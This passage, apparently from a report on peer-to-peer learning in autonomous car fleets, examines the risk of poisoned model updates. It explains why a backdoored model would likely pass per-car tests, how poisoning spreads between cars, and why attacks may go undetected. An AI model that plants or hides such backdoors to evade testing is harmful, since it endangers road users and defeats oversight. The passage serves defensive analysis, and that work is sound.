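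Peer-to-peer learning makes models much harder to test. Engineers can test a model once if the manufacturer sends the same one to 100,000 cars, but if the cars train with their neighbours, there are soon 100,000 slightly different models, and each changes after every exchange. The cars would have to test their own models. For example, each car could run its model on a fixed set of pictures after each round and return to an earlier version if the new one did worse, but a model with a backdoor would probably still pass this test.

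Repairs would be harder too. A manufacturer that finds a poisoned update on a server can withdraw the model that contains it. Among peers, cars that met the sender would already have merged the update into their models and passed it on to other cars. Without a record of every exchange, the only sure remedy would be to reset the whole fleet to a model from before the attack.

### The record of attacks

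Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that knowledge of AI security in autonomous driving was limited to theory and experiments in controlled environments such as laboratories. They warned that this could change quickly as cars became more automated, and recommended that the industry prepare incident response plans. Their assessment is five years old and covers attacks on AI in cars generally, so it doesn't show whether anyone has attacked a learning fleet since.

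So few fleets share models that an absence of known attacks would be weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 fleets had each operated for a year without an attack, a standard calculation would put the yearly rate of attacks per fleet below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With no fleets to observe, the calculation gives no limit. It also assumes that companies notice every attack. If they noticed only one in ten, the same record would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Past rates are also a poor guide when attackers can wait until a fleet is large enough to be worth attacking.

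Companies would probably miss some attacks, because a model can make mistakes either from poisoning or from too little training on conditions such as snow. Zhang and colleagues showed in a simulated platoon that both problems can cause the same kind of crash. To tell them apart, investigators would need copies of the models and updates from before the crash, and a peer-to-peer fleet has no server that keeps them.
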